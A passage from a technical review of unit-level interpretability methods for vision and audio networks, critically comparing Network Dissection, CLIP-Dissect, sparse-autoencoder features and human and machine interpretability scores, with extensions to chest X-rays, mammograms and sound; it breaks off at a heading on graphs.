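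The token grid is as fine as that of VGG-16's last convolutional layer, so resolution is not a major problem. Attention is a more serious one, because it can move information across the whole image from the first block onwards. A token over the wall may carry information about the lamp beside it. If a unit is active there, the activation counts as an error under IoU, even though the unit may be responding to the lamp.

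The fixed patches can also affect alignment scores. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found an SAE feature for L-shaped corners in the earliest layer they studied. It responds when a corner lies neatly within the patch grid, but not when it is split across several patches. Shifting the image by a few pixels could therefore change the feature's score for "corner".

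They also found features that respond to position, such as a certain row, column or patch, and these could mislead Network Dissection. Suppose a unit is active on one patch near the top of every picture, whatever the patch shows. That is 1 of 196 locations, or 0.51%, almost exactly the share that the method's threshold allows. If ceilings cover 2% of all pixels but fill that patch in 20% of the pictures, the overlap is about 0.1% of all pixels. The IoU is then 0.1 / (0.5 + 2 − 0.1), or about 0.042, so the unit would pass as a ceiling detector even though it doesn't respond to ceilings. Turning the pictures upside down would expose the mistake by moving the ceilings away from that patch.

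### Labels layer by layer

Dorszewski and colleagues avoid maps and label whole pictures with CLIP-Dissect. They compared four ViTs with the same architecture but different training:

- sup-ViT, trained on labelled pictures
- DINOv2, trained on 142 million pictures without labels
- MAE, trained to fill in missing parts of pictures
- CLIP, trained on pictures and captions

The probing data were 113,305 pictures from ImageNet and Broden, and the candidate labels were 20,000 common English words.

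In all four networks, colour was the main category in the first layer and almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers. Objects, animals and plants dominated the later layers. The pictures that activated the units most strongly also became more complex with depth, except in DINOv2, where complexity peaked in the middle layers.

A convolutional network builds up from small regions of the image, so this order is partly built into its design. The same order appears in ViTs, even though they can combine distant parts of the image from the start. The instability of CLIP-Dissect's labels doesn't affect this result, because a unit whose label changes from "green" to "turquoise" still counts as a colour unit.

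However, this pattern is stronger evidence about layers than about units. If an early layer contains mostly information about colour, almost any direction in it will match colours better than objects, so the same pattern could appear after a random rotation of the 768 coordinates. Repeating the 2017 rotation experiment on these layers would show how much the labels for individual units add to what is known about the layer.

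The number of different labels is harder to interpret. It was below 100 in early layers and about twice as high in late ones, partly because many early units shared a label; in the first layer of sup-ViT, 19 units had the label "green". But the labels in the study include only 45 colour words and 74 texture words, compared with 449 words for objects and machines, so a layer whose units divided the colours very finely would still have few different labels.

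The cut-off also rules out some comparisons. Dorszewski and colleagues kept only units that scored above their layer's average. This left about 320 of the 768 coordinates in a typical ViT layer (42%) and 893 of the 2,048 units in the last layer of a ResNet-50 (44%). These shares are similar largely because of the rule, so they are not evidence that the two architectures are equally easy to label. With a fixed cut-off, DINOv2 would have had noticeably more concepts than the other models.

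Further training on a narrow task reduced the variety of labels in late layers. After training on eight types of blood cell, the networks had more colour and texture units and fewer object units. After training on 200 bird species, the labels in CLIP's late layers shifted strongly towards animals and plants, while those in sup-ViT and DINOv2 changed little, even though both classified the birds more accurately than CLIP. A shift in labels towards the task therefore doesn't indicate better performance. The labels for the blood-cell networks still came from ImageNet and Broden, whose pictures look nothing like blood cells.

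The ranking of the ViTs depends on what counts as a concept. Dorszewski and colleagues usually found the most labels in sup-ViT and the fewest in MAE. Vielhaben and colleagues grouped tokens by their whole pattern of activity instead of labelling coordinates, and concluded that networks trained with more supervision have less semantic structure. The two results don't strictly conflict, since a network can have many differently labelled coordinates even if its overall activity is poorly organised by meaning. Neither method gives a simple ranking of how much the networks represent.

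### Learned features against raw coordinates

Kim and colleagues compared learned directions with raw units directly. They trained SAEs on the residual stream at each layer of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. Raters then looked at a random mixture of SAE features and raw neurons, 640 per layer, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each was interpretable, without knowing which type it was. Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated the SAE features significantly more interpretable than the neurons at every layer.

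The researchers also labelled 6,600 features by hand instead of with CLIP, using learned directions instead of coordinates. They found the same progression from colours and lines to objects, which supports the view that the progression is a property of the layers. Features from early layers often looked meaningless until raters saw the single patch that activated them most. CLIP-Dissect compares whole pictures, so it could easily miss a corner or a short line and give only the main colour.

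A second test measured how much a small set of parts contributes to the network's answer. Kim and colleagues kept the parts that seemed most important for a class and replaced the activity of all the others with its median value. *Faithfulness* is the share of the evidence for the class that then remains, averaged over sets of different sizes.

| Network | Random raw neurons | Selected raw neurons | Random features | Selected features |
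|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 24.9% | 61.4% | 30.2% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 24.7% | 42.8% | 27.5% | 85.1% |
| CLIP | 25.0% | 32.4% | 27.0% | 82.3% |

Random features do little better than random neurons, so the selected features do better mostly because the selection works. For CLIP, carefully selected raw neurons are barely better than random ones. But an SAE has more features to choose from than the 768 coordinates, which may explain some of the difference.

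The raw neurons here seem to be the coordinates of the residual stream. If so, both results are what one would expect from a layer without a privileged basis. They are strong evidence for learned directions over such coordinates, but they provide little evidence about the 3,072 MLP neurons in each block and even less about convolutional channels.

### Whether transformer units are more polysemantic

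Kim and colleagues start from the claim that ViTs are more polysemantic than convolutional networks, and cite three sources for it. Only one, by Dreyer and colleagues, measures units in ViTs. The other two are by Elhage and various colleagues. One of these, *Toy Models of Superposition*, discusses polysemantic units in real networks, but the transformers it covers are language models, where Elhage and colleagues say neurons in the first MLP layer are often extremely polysemantic. Their vision example is InceptionV1, a convolutional network where polysemantic neurons become more common with depth.

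For each unit, Dreyer and colleagues take about 30 of the pictures that activate it most, crop them to the relevant region, and use another network to turn each crop into a vector vᵢ. The unit's *clarity* is the average similarity between pairs of crops:

clarity = (1 / n(n − 1)) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)

A separate measure of polysemanticity splits the crops into two clusters and computes how different the clusters are. Both measures had correlations above 0.74 with human judgements. In the second-to-last layer, ResNet units had higher clarity than ViT units.

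A unit can have low clarity without being polysemantic. If half of a unit's 30 crops show cats and half show cars, with a similarity of 0.8 within each group and 0.2 between them, its clarity is about 0.49. A unit that responds only to silvery surfaces could have the same clarity if its crops showed cutlery, cars and fish. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that abstract concepts lower clarity.

The comparison also involves several differences besides architecture, including how the pictures were cropped. The crops for convolutional networks came from a method that traces which pixels matter to a unit. That method was not available for ViTs, so their crops came from enlarged activity maps instead. If the ViT crops include more background, that alone will lower clarity.

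The number of units may also matter. The second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, while a base-size ViT has 768 numbers per token. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that the narrower ResNet-18, with 512 units in that layer, is more polysemantic because it has too few units for its concepts. A ViT might do worse than a wide ResNet for the same reason.

They offer another explanation for the ViTs. ResNets use a nonlinear function that replaces negative values with zero, so high activity tends to go with a specific pattern, whereas ViTs often use other functions, which let signals overlap. This is plausible, but they did not test it. In a standard ViT, the final classifier takes its inputs straight from the residual stream after normalisation, with no nonlinear function applied to each value. If those values are the units in the comparison, then channels with a privileged basis are being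 compared with coordinates that lack one. MLP neurons from the same ViT might do much better.

*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) gives two possible causes of polysemantic units, and each would call for a different remedy. If the basis is not privileged, choosing better axes may be enough. If the layer stores more concepts than it has dimensions, no rotation can give each concept its own axis, and the remedy is a larger set of directions, such as SAE features.

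Convolutional units can be polysemantic too. *PURE* (2024) split the top images for each of 2,048 units in a convolutional network into two clusters and found signs of polysemanticity in a few hundred units. Results can also vary between layers of the same network. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025), the median score in one late stage of an image network was higher than three quarters of the scores in the stage before it. A difference between a late ViT layer and an early convolutional layer could therefore be due to depth rather than architecture.

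Other measurements are mixed. In the examples *VisionLogic* shows, the ViT tends to use more detectors for each visual concept than the ResNet. This suggests a more distributed code, but it doesn't show that individual units respond to several concepts. In the rating study by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, the ResNet-50 scored slightly higher than the ViT on human ratings alone, but slightly lower when SigLIP's estimates were added.

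Training seems to matter as much as architecture. Dorszewski and colleagues report an average CLIP-Dissect score of 0.21 for both the ResNet-50 and DINOv2, and 0.17 for the other three ViTs, which have the same architecture as DINOv2. Dreyer and colleagues likewise found that a ResNet-50 trained for longer had clearer units than the standard one.

The general claim about ViTs therefore goes beyond its evidence. A fairer test would compare MLP neurons, measured just after the nonlinearity, with the channels of a convolutional layer of similar width and depth. Both networks would need the same training images and the same method for producing crops.

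## People and machines judging units in nine, then 835, vision models

Researchers can compare architectures without labelling any units. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed people some of the pictures a unit responds to most and least strongly, and tested whether they could predict its response to other pictures.

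There were two reasons to expect larger networks to do well. A network with more units has less need to store several features in each one, and networks trained on more pictures tend to make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features people also use.

### The two-choice task

In each trial, the participant sees nine pictures that produce very high activity in one unit and nine that produce very low activity, followed by two new pictures, the *queries*, one from each extreme. The participant picks the query they think produces higher activity and rates their confidence on a three-point scale. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. For a convolutional channel, activity is averaged over the whole picture.

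To build the trials, Zimmermann and colleagues ranked the ImageNet training pictures by the unit's activity. They took reference pictures from the top 180 and queries from the next 20, then did the same at the bottom of the ranking. All the high-activity pictures therefore come from the top 0.017% (200 of about 1.2 million). In a second version of the task, the reference pictures were synthetic images generated to produce extreme activity.

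The nine networks differ in several ways:

- **Size and design:** GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters), ResNet-50, the wider WideResNet-50, the deeper DenseNet-201, the vision transformer ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B (89 million parameters)
- **Training data:** versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B trained with CLIP's method on 400 million pictures with captions
- **Robustness:** a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input

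The study covered 767 units. For each network, Zimmermann and colleagues usually drew a layer at random and then a unit from that layer, so that wide layers would not dominate the sample. Thirty people judged each unit. If people are right about a unit 80% of the time, a score based on 30 answers has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the scores of single units are fairly noisy.

More than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks. Zimmermann and colleagues published the accepted and rejected responses as the ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI) dataset.

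### About 80% correct for every network

With natural reference pictures, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks. Neither more parameters nor more training data raised the score. ConvNeXt and ViT did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, from 2014, but most differences between networks were not statistically significant. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85% and had no clear relation to the score.

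The study could easily have missed differences of less than 5 points between networks. In a pilot, the scores of units in the same network had a standard deviation of about 15 points, so with 84 units per network, the difference between two networks' mean scores has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Zimmermann and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of 10 points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice. The results are good evidence that scale doesn't produce a gain that large, but it could still produce a gain of 2 or 3 points.

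Synthetic reference pictures helped less than natural ones for every network tested with both. They helped more for the robust ResNet-50 than for the standard one, but natural pictures still helped far more for both. Zimmermann and colleagues left the two transformers out of this comparison because they found no sound way to generate synthetic pictures for them.

For most networks, a layer's position hardly predicted its score. In the two CLIP networks, however, later layers strongly tended to score higher. The same architectures trained on ImageNet alone showed much weaker trends. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that large training sets may make later layers easier to interpret and early ones harder. But CLIP also learns from captions instead of class labels, so the cause may be the training task rather than the amount of data.

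### Less extreme pictures

The 80% figure applies only to the extremes of a unit's activity. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-50 and its CLIP version with queries from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activity, keeping the same reference pictures. Performance fell steeply even at the 99th percentile, where it was close to chance with synthetic reference pictures.

The first of these changes moves the high-activity queries about sixty times further down the ranking, although Zimmermann and colleagues describe it as small. The original queries ranked between 181st and 200th, while a picture at the 99th percentile ranks about 12,000th.

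A steep fall is to be expected for a very selective unit. Each ImageNet class makes up about 0.1% of the training pictures, so a perfect detector of Monarch butterflies would respond strongly to about 1,200 of them. The picture ranked 12,000th would not show a Monarch, and knowing that the unit detects Monarchs would not help anyone choose between two pictures without one. The result therefore shows that people's understanding of what drives the strongest responses is a poor guide to the rest of the unit's activity, but not that this understanding is wrong.

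Another possible explanation is that some units are polysemantic. If a unit's moderate activity comes from a different concept than its strongest activity, the reference pictures don't reveal that concept. Zimmermann and colleagues argue against this because the distribution of activity has a single peak and tapers off smoothly. That makes two clearly separate peaks unlikely, but responses to two concepts can overlap and form one smooth curve.

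The units that people found easiest to judge at extreme activity were not reliably easy on the harder task, so a good score on the original task is weak evidence that someone can predict moderate activity.

### Replacing the participants

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a function that measures how alike two pictures look. The paper's Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is the average probability that this function picks the right query.

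Let E⁺ be the nine reference pictures with high activity and E⁻ the nine with low activity. For a query q, s(q, E) is the average similarity between q and the pictures in E. The score then follows in three steps:

1. Calculate how much closer each query is to the high-activity set: Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻).
2. Compare the high-activity query q⁺ with the low-activity query q⁻: p = σ((Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)) / α), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).
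3. Average p over 20 trials with different pictures.

Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.5 to the high-activity set and 0.3 to the low-activity set, and q⁻ has 0.3 and 0.4. Then Δ(q⁺) is 0.2 and Δ(q⁻) is −0.1. With α = 0.16, p is about 0.87. If the two queries had the same Δ, p would be 0.5.

Zimmermann and colleagues fitted only one parameter, α, using 5% of the units in IMI. It affects the function's confidence but not which query it picks. The value of 0.16 makes sense only as a divisor, because cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1 and multiplying the difference by 0.16 could never give a score above about 0.65.

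The similarity function, DreamSim, uses several image networks to turn each picture into a list of numbers, then computes the cosine between two lists. Its developers tuned it to human judgements of which pictures look alike. Two older functions, LPIPS and DISTS, gave similar results for whole networks but predicted the human scores of single units less well.

### How closely the score follows human judgement

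The MIS correlates with the human scores at 0.98 when averaged by network and at 0.80 across single units. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that noise in the human scores would limit even an excellent predictor to about 0.82 across units.

The correlation of 0.98 is less informative than it looks. It covers 14 conditions, because two of the nine networks appear in several settings. These probably include the harder versions of the task, whose much lower human scores would widen the range of scores and raise the correlation. The nine networks scored so similarly on the easy task that they would be hard to rank precisely by any method. The correlation across units is more convincing because the scores of single units vary widely.

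Zimmermann and colleagues also tested units that people had not yet judged, selecting the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest from GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50. The high-MIS units averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the low-MIS units averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in the ResNet-50. They then ran the two-choice task with 236 new participants. As predicted, people did best on the high-MIS units and worst on the low-MIS units, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation between MIS and human scores on the new units was 0.85, though choosing units from the two extremes tends to raise a correlation.

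Zimmermann and colleagues did not change anything inside the networks, though they call this a causal intervention. They made a successful prediction about new units, as a replacement for human raters must, but this is not evidence that the units affect the networks' answers.

The MIS resembles the clarity measure of Dreyer and colleagues, but it also uses a unit's weakest pictures, which clarity leaves out.

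### A survey of 835 networks

Scoring every unit of a network takes less than an hour on average on one graphics processor. Zimmermann and colleagues scored over 70 million units in 835 networks, and they estimate that using human participants instead would have cost more than a billion dollars. Nearly all the networks came from the public library timm, and all were trained at least partly on ImageNet.

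The average MIS of a network ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. The best units scored about equally well in most networks, so the differences came mainly from the worst ones. A few networks, including some ResMLP and gMixer models, had a separate group of units that scored just above 0.5, close to chance. These two designs use neither convolution nor attention. People never judged units from them, so the human evidence for the score doesn't directly cover them.

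Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to have a lower MIS, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. Accuracy therefore accounts for about 30% of the variation in MIS between networks. Many of the 835 networks are closely related, such as ResNet-50s trained with different recipes, so they provide less independent evidence than 835 unrelated networks would.

Some accurate networks score nearly as well as GoogLeNet:

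| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Average MIS |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalisation | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02 small, a vision transformer | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| CAFormer B36 | 88.1% | 0.864 |

These networks have some of the best combinations of accuracy and MIS in the survey, so they are not typical. But they show that high accuracy doesn't require a low MIS. The ResNet is 12 points more accurate than GoogLeNet, but its MIS is only 0.007 lower.

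It is also unclear how much the ranking matters in practice. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) set 10 percentage points as a meaningful difference between networks. The averages in the survey span 11 points, so nearly every pair of networks differs by less than 10.

The choice of units may partly explain the weaker results for transformers. Zimmermann and colleagues' examples from IMI include a coordinate of a CLIP transformer's MLP output and a coordinate after a normalisation layer in ViT. Neither belongs to a privileged basis, so MLP neurons might give better results.

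### Layer position and width

In the survey, linear and convolutional layers scored slightly higher than normalisation layers. A typical network's score starts high, falls over the first fifth of its depth, then rises steadily until it drops again in the last tenth. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that deeper and wider layers are easier to interpret.

Their main rank correlations use averages over groups of layers, which hide most of the differences between single layers. The table compares these correlations with those for ungrouped layers. Width is relative to other layers in the same network.

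| Relation with MIS | Grouped layers | Single layers |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, convolutional and linear layers | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Depth, batch-normalisation layers | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Depth, layer-normalisation layers | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Width, convolutional and linear layers | 0.70 | 0.24 |

The effect of depth is moderate and appears in several types of layer, but the effect of width is weak. The grouped figure for width is based on only five averages. Zimmermann and colleagues also acknowledge that later layers are often wider, so the apparent effect of width may be an effect of depth. They suggest making layers wider as one way to improve interpretability. This is worth testing directly, but WideResNet-50 did not noticeably outperform ResNet-50 in the human study.

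Features learned by sparse autoencoders brought no clear benefit in a GoogLeNet layer whose units already averaged 0.912. In a ResNet-50 layer whose units averaged 0.854, they reached up to 0.922, with ten times as many features as the layer had units. Learned features may therefore help most where the original units are hard to interpret.

### The course of training

Zimmermann and colleagues also followed a ResNet-50 through 100 passes over ImageNet. Its average MIS was above chance before training, rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, and then declined while accuracy improved. The later layers gained most in the first pass.

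To measure what training has added, one should compare a network's score with that of an untrained copy, not with 50%. Barez and colleagues define the utility of an explanation as people's rate of correct predictions with it, minus their rate without it. In the two-choice task, 50% seems the natural rate without reference pictures. However, units with random weights already respond to simple properties such as colour, and the pictures can reveal these, so a score above 50% may partly reflect what was there before training.

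Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with features that are more useful but harder to recognise. The pictures for units whose scores fell most seem to fit this explanation, but it is still a hypothesis.

Network Dissection, by contrast, found that object and part detectors began to appear in the scene-trained AlexNet after slightly more than one pass through the training set, roughly when the ResNet-50's MIS began to fall. Bau and colleagues also found no sign that units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer detect textures or materials before they become object or part detectors.

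These results come from different architectures, training pictures and layers, so they don't refute the hypothesis. They can also both be right, because a unit that changes from "green" to "golf course" may add a concept to Network Dissection's count while becoming harder to judge from eighteen pictures.

### What a high score leaves open

The human score and the MIS measure whether a person or a machine, respectively, can predict which of two pictures activates a unit more strongly, but neither identifies a concept. A participant can succeed without being able to say what the pictures have in common, and the scores don't show whether "lamp", "table lamp" or "household object" is the right label.

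A unit can also score well while responding to unrelated concepts. Suppose that two pictures of the same kind have a similarity of 0.8, any other two have 0.2, and the low-activity pictures have nothing in common. For a unit that responds only to cats, Δ(q⁺) is 0.6 and Δ(q⁻) is 0, so its MIS is about 0.98. If the high-activity pictures are half cats and half cars, Δ(q⁺) falls to 0.3 and the MIS to about 0.87, which is still well within the survey's range of network averages. People might do even better on the mixed unit, because they only need to notice that a query resembles some of the reference pictures.

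A unit can also score highly because its low-activity pictures are alike. If they all show blue sky and the high-activity pictures have nothing in common, the same calculation again gives about 0.98. A participant could likewise recognise the sky and choose the other picture. But many of the tested units are outputs of convolutional or normalisation layers, and in many networks the next step replaces negative values with zero. Later layers may then receive no information from this unit about the difference between blue sky and any other picture with negative activity, so the unit would get a high score for a distinction that the rest of the network never uses.

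These weaknesses matter more if developers train networks for a high MIS, which Zimmermann and colleagues hope will become possible. They warn that such networks could score well while their inner workings remain obscure.

### GoogLeNet first or ResNet first

Network Dissection ranked ResNet-152 first and GoogLeNet behind VGG, while the MIS puts GoogLeNet ahead of every other network in the survey, including several versions of ResNet-152. The two methods differ in almost every respect:

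| | Network Dissection | MIS survey |
|---|---|---|
| Result for a network | Number of different concepts matched | Average score of its units |
| Layers | Last convolutional layer | All except the first and last |
| Probing pictures | Broden | ImageNet training set |
| Activity of a channel | Separate value at each location | Average over the picture |
| Activity used | Top 0.5% of locations | 200 highest and 200 lowest pictures |

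The most important difference is probably that Network Dissection produces a count, while MIS is averaged across units. Suppose one layer has 250 units, all with an MIS of 0.90. Another has 2,000 units, of which 500 score 0.95 and the rest 0.80. The second layer's 500 high-scoring units are twice the first layer's total, but its average is lower, at 0.84. Adding units that match no concept doesn't reduce Network Dissection's count, but adding units that people can't predict lowers the average MIS.

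Width therefore helps ResNet-152 much more in Network Dissection's ranking than in the survey. But when Zhou and colleagues divided by the number of units, VGG came first, not GoogLeNet, so the use of counts can explain only part of the conflict.

The choice of layers also affects the scores. Network Dissection scored one late layer, where object detectors are most common, while the survey's average includes many earlier layers, so a network with an excellent last convolutional layer could still get a mediocre average. In the human study, GoogLeNet may have had a small advantage because its units came only from the last layers of its main building blocks, while other convolutional networks also contributed units from normalisation layers.

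Training data probably explain less, since Bau and colleagues also compared networks trained on ImageNet. The probing pictures may matter more, because the survey tests every network on ImageNet, although some were first trained on much larger and more varied collections. Units for concepts that are rare in ImageNet could look confusing when tested on its pictures, which would favour a network trained only on ImageNet, such as GoogLeNet.

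Some of the conflict may also remain when both methods score the same unit. Averaging over the picture favours units that respond to something large, such as a background or an overall colour, while IoU can reward a unit that outlines a small lamp, provided that "lamp" is among the labels. In Network Dissection's rotation experiment, Zhou and colleagues found a mixture of units for heads. The pictures that activated it most strongly looked very consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit. People would probably have done well on that mixture in the two-choice task.

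Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 study compares its scores with IoU. Zimmermann and colleagues came closest in 2023, when they tested whether people do better on units whose activity is concentrated in one part of the picture. Such units might be expected to outline objects well. The correlations ranged only from −0.24 to 0.14 across the networks tested, so sharply localised activity does not seem to make a unit easier for people to predict. This is only indirect evidence about IoU, because a localised response can be in the wrong place.

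It would be fairly easy to compare the two scores directly by calculating both IoU and MIS, with the same probing pictures, for every unit in the last convolutional layers of a GoogLeNet and a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. If GoogLeNet's average MIS were still higher in that layer while ResNet matched more concepts, the choice of layers and pictures could not be the main cause of the conflict. The correlation between the two scores across single units would also show how often people can predict the responses of a unit that matches a label.

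## Dissection carried to medical images, sound, graphs and image-reading text models

Nearly all the units discussed so far belong to networks trained on everyday photographs, for which researchers already had thousands of outlined objects and a long list of concept names. In other domains, outlines may be scarce, because few people can outline a lung disease, for example, or may make no sense, as with sound recordings, which have no pixels. To score units in these domains, researchers have to choose a new concept list and often a substitute for the outline, and both choices affect the score.

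### Chest X-rays

Network Dissection needs the fewest changes for chest X-rays. In *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models*, Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues (2021) kept its usual 0.5% activity threshold and 0.04 cut-off but replaced Broden with two collections of X-rays. One has boxes around eight pathologies, such as pneumonia, and the other has outlines of pathologies, parts of the lungs and medical apparatus. Khakzar and colleagues count 14 distinct concepts, though it isn't clear whether that figure covers both collections.

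A unit scored against eight pathologies has far fewer chances of a match than one scored against Broden's 1,197 concepts. Suppose each unrelated concept has a 0.5% chance of passing the cut-off by luck, independently of the others. A meaningless unit then has about a 4% chance of counting as a detector with eight concepts, and a 99.8% chance with 1,197. A short list can also miss real detectors, since a unit that reliably detects ribs can't match any of the eight pathologies. Detector counts for an X-ray network and a scene network therefore aren't comparable, even with the same cut-off.

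Comparing X-ray networks with one another makes more sense, because Khakzar and colleagues used the same architecture (DenseNet-121) and the same concepts for each. A network trained to recognise pathologies had 65 detectors. A second copy, whose training gave more weight to rare pathologies, had 100, including three times as many for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid instead of air), but classified X-rays no better. Khakzar and colleagues report one count for each network, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain after retraining.

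Some networks were trained without labels that named specific pathologies. One group was trained only to rate the severity of COVID-19. Networks in this group that rated six lung regions separately had more detectors than those that gave one overall rating. Two other networks were trained only to separate healthy from unhealthy X-rays. With ordinary training, most detectors were for an enlarged heart or the area around the heart. When training gave extra weight to the rarer class, detectors for pneumonia and consolidation also appeared.

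These labels are less convincing because Khakzar and colleagues compute the score only from X-rays that show the pathology, so a unit's false alarms on other X-rays don't lower it. The original formula, from Bau and colleagues, adds up pixels over all pictures with labels of the relevant type.

Suppose 10% of the X-rays show an enlarged heart, and the box marking it covers 10% of each of those pictures. A unit that responds to every heart, enlarged or not, is active on 0.5% of each picture, always inside the heart. On the X-rays with enlarged hearts, its IoU is 0.5 / 10, or 0.05, so it passes as an enlarged-heart detector. Over all the X-rays, its IoU would be about 0.034, and it would fail. A unit active only on enlarged hearts could score 0.5 by either method. A count of detectors based only on the X-rays with enlarged hearts would treat the two units alike, despite the tenfold difference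 in their scores.

The only baseline is each network's starting point. Two of the severity networks gained detectors during training, especially for consolidation. But both started from weights trained on other images, so the comparison doesn't show how many detectors a network with random weights would have.

Khakzar and colleagues also estimated how much each unit contributed to the severity rating. In several severe cases, a consolidation unit contributed most. This is some evidence that the unit plays the role its label suggests, although they did not test this by removing the unit.

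### Mammograms

Outlining findings on mammograms takes an expert, and some properties, such as the density of the whole breast, are hard to outline at all. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses text instead of outlines. It applies CLIP-Dissect with a different labelling model, or *dissector*, called Mammo-CLIP, which learned from mammograms and written reports. The team worked with two radiologists to compile 763 concepts, of which 369 are about mammography, such as "rim-like calcification", and 394 are everyday words.

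The main comparison is between an image network trained on ImageNet and a copy trained further on mammograms. A layer counts as having learned a concept if the concept's similarity to a unit reaches a threshold based on the layer's average similarity. When both networks processed mammograms, the mammography-trained one had more concepts of both kinds. The ImageNet network's labels included "Shih-Tzu" and "goblet".

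However, the two networks were dissected with different tools. The mammography-trained network was dissected with Mammo-CLIP. The dissector for the other combined the ImageNet network itself with a text model trained on biomedical writing, and the paper mentions no training to match images with phrases across the two. Without such training, the labels for the ImageNet network could be close to random and so reveal little about its units.

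An appendix compares the networks more fairly by using the general-purpose CLIP to label both, with 5,000 ImageNet pictures. This reverses the order, and the ImageNet network has more concepts of both kinds, including those about mammography, although 2,000 of the pictures show only dog breeds. Because the count includes mammography concepts assigned on the basis of dog pictures, it does not measure knowledge of mammograms.

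The mammography-trained network did better again on a mixture of mammograms and ImageNet pictures, but the two networks again had different dissectors. The obvious missing test is to label both networks with Mammo-CLIP on the same mammograms.

Salahuddin and colleagues looked more closely at the labels of two units. For one of them, unit 242, all five of the best labels contain the word "calcification", and all five of its top pictures show calcifications. After consulting a radiologist, they confirmed three of the five labels. A fourth, "secretory calcification", did not fit the pictures, and the fifth, "stable calcification", can't be judged from a single mammogram because it describes a lack of change over time. They suspect that the match depends on the keyword rather than the whole phrase. The unit may well detect calcifications, but the method can't reliably identify which kind.

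For unit 451, four of the five best labels mention breast implants, and four of the top five pictures show them. But half of the 84 probing pictures show implants, so a unit unrelated to implants would have at least four in its top five about 18% of the time, and in a layer with hundreds of units, some would do so by chance.

The keyword problem also affects the results on further training. After training to recognise suspicious calcifications, the network gained labels for several benign kinds, such as "eggshell calcification", and lost "amorphous calcification", which the paper treats as malignant. The units may have changed, or a different phrase containing the same keyword may have scored slightly higher.

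The concepts that the mammography-trained network failed to match give the method some support. Of these 54 distinct mammography-related concepts, 24 come from ultrasound or MRI and do not belong in mammograms.

### Sound

Time labels for each sound in a recording could replace the outlines used for images, but the models that produce such labels recognise few kinds of sound. *AND* (Audio Network Dissection; Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024) instead uses whole clips and describes each one in words with a captioning model. It compares these captions with every concept on a list and labels the unit with the concept that best matches its activity across the clips. For most experiments, the list is the 50 classes of ESC50, a collection of short recordings of sounds such as cows and water drops.

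The method can also produce labels without a list. A language model summarises the captions of the clips that activate a unit most, then separately summarises the captions of those that activate it least. The method removes anything that appears in both summaries and uses the remaining words about sound as labels.

Wu and colleagues tested three networks, all trained at least partly on ESC50. AST learned from labelled sounds throughout. The other two were copies of BEATs, which first learned from unlabelled sounds. Training then continued in every layer of one copy (the fine-tuned copy) but only in the last layer of the other (the frozen copy).

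The list-based method correctly labelled 100% of output units in AST, 76% in the fine-tuned BEATs and 58% in the frozen BEATs. Output units are an easy test because training ties each one to a known label, one of the 50 concepts on the list.

Online workers gave unsatisfactory descriptions of hidden units, so Wu and colleagues did the rating themselves. On a scale from 1 to 5, labels from a larger list of sound concepts averaged 3.24 for 120 AST units, and the summaries averaged 3.49. These ratings are not independent and rely on only five top clips per unit.

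A stronger test was to remove all the hidden units labelled with one class, such as "water drops", and see whether the network lost more confidence on that class than on the other 49. The table gives the average loss of confidence over all 50 classes.

| Units removed | AST, target class | AST, other classes | Fine-tuned BEATs, target class | Fine-tuned BEATs, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
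| 3,000 random units | 13.52 | 13.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Units with the class as a list label | 7.18 | 7.41 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Units with the class in their summary | 10.73 | 6.83 | 2.00 | 0.51 |

The list-based method labelled every output unit of AST correctly, but in the hidden layers it was no more selective than random choice. One reason may be that it gave every unit its three best labels whether or not they fitted, so each class was assigned to 6% of the units on average. Labels from the summaries had a selective effect in both networks, though only a slight one in the frozen BEATs (0.65 against 0.55).

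Wu and colleagues also conclude that training without labels encourages units to respond to a wider range of sounds. The best evidence comes from the two copies of BEATs, which share an architecture and early training. The top clips for units in later layers had more in common in the fine-tuned copy than in the frozen one. But the probing clips came from ESC50, and only the fine-tuned copy's hidden units had adapted to that dataset. The frozen copy's units might look more consistent on a broader collection.

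### Graphs

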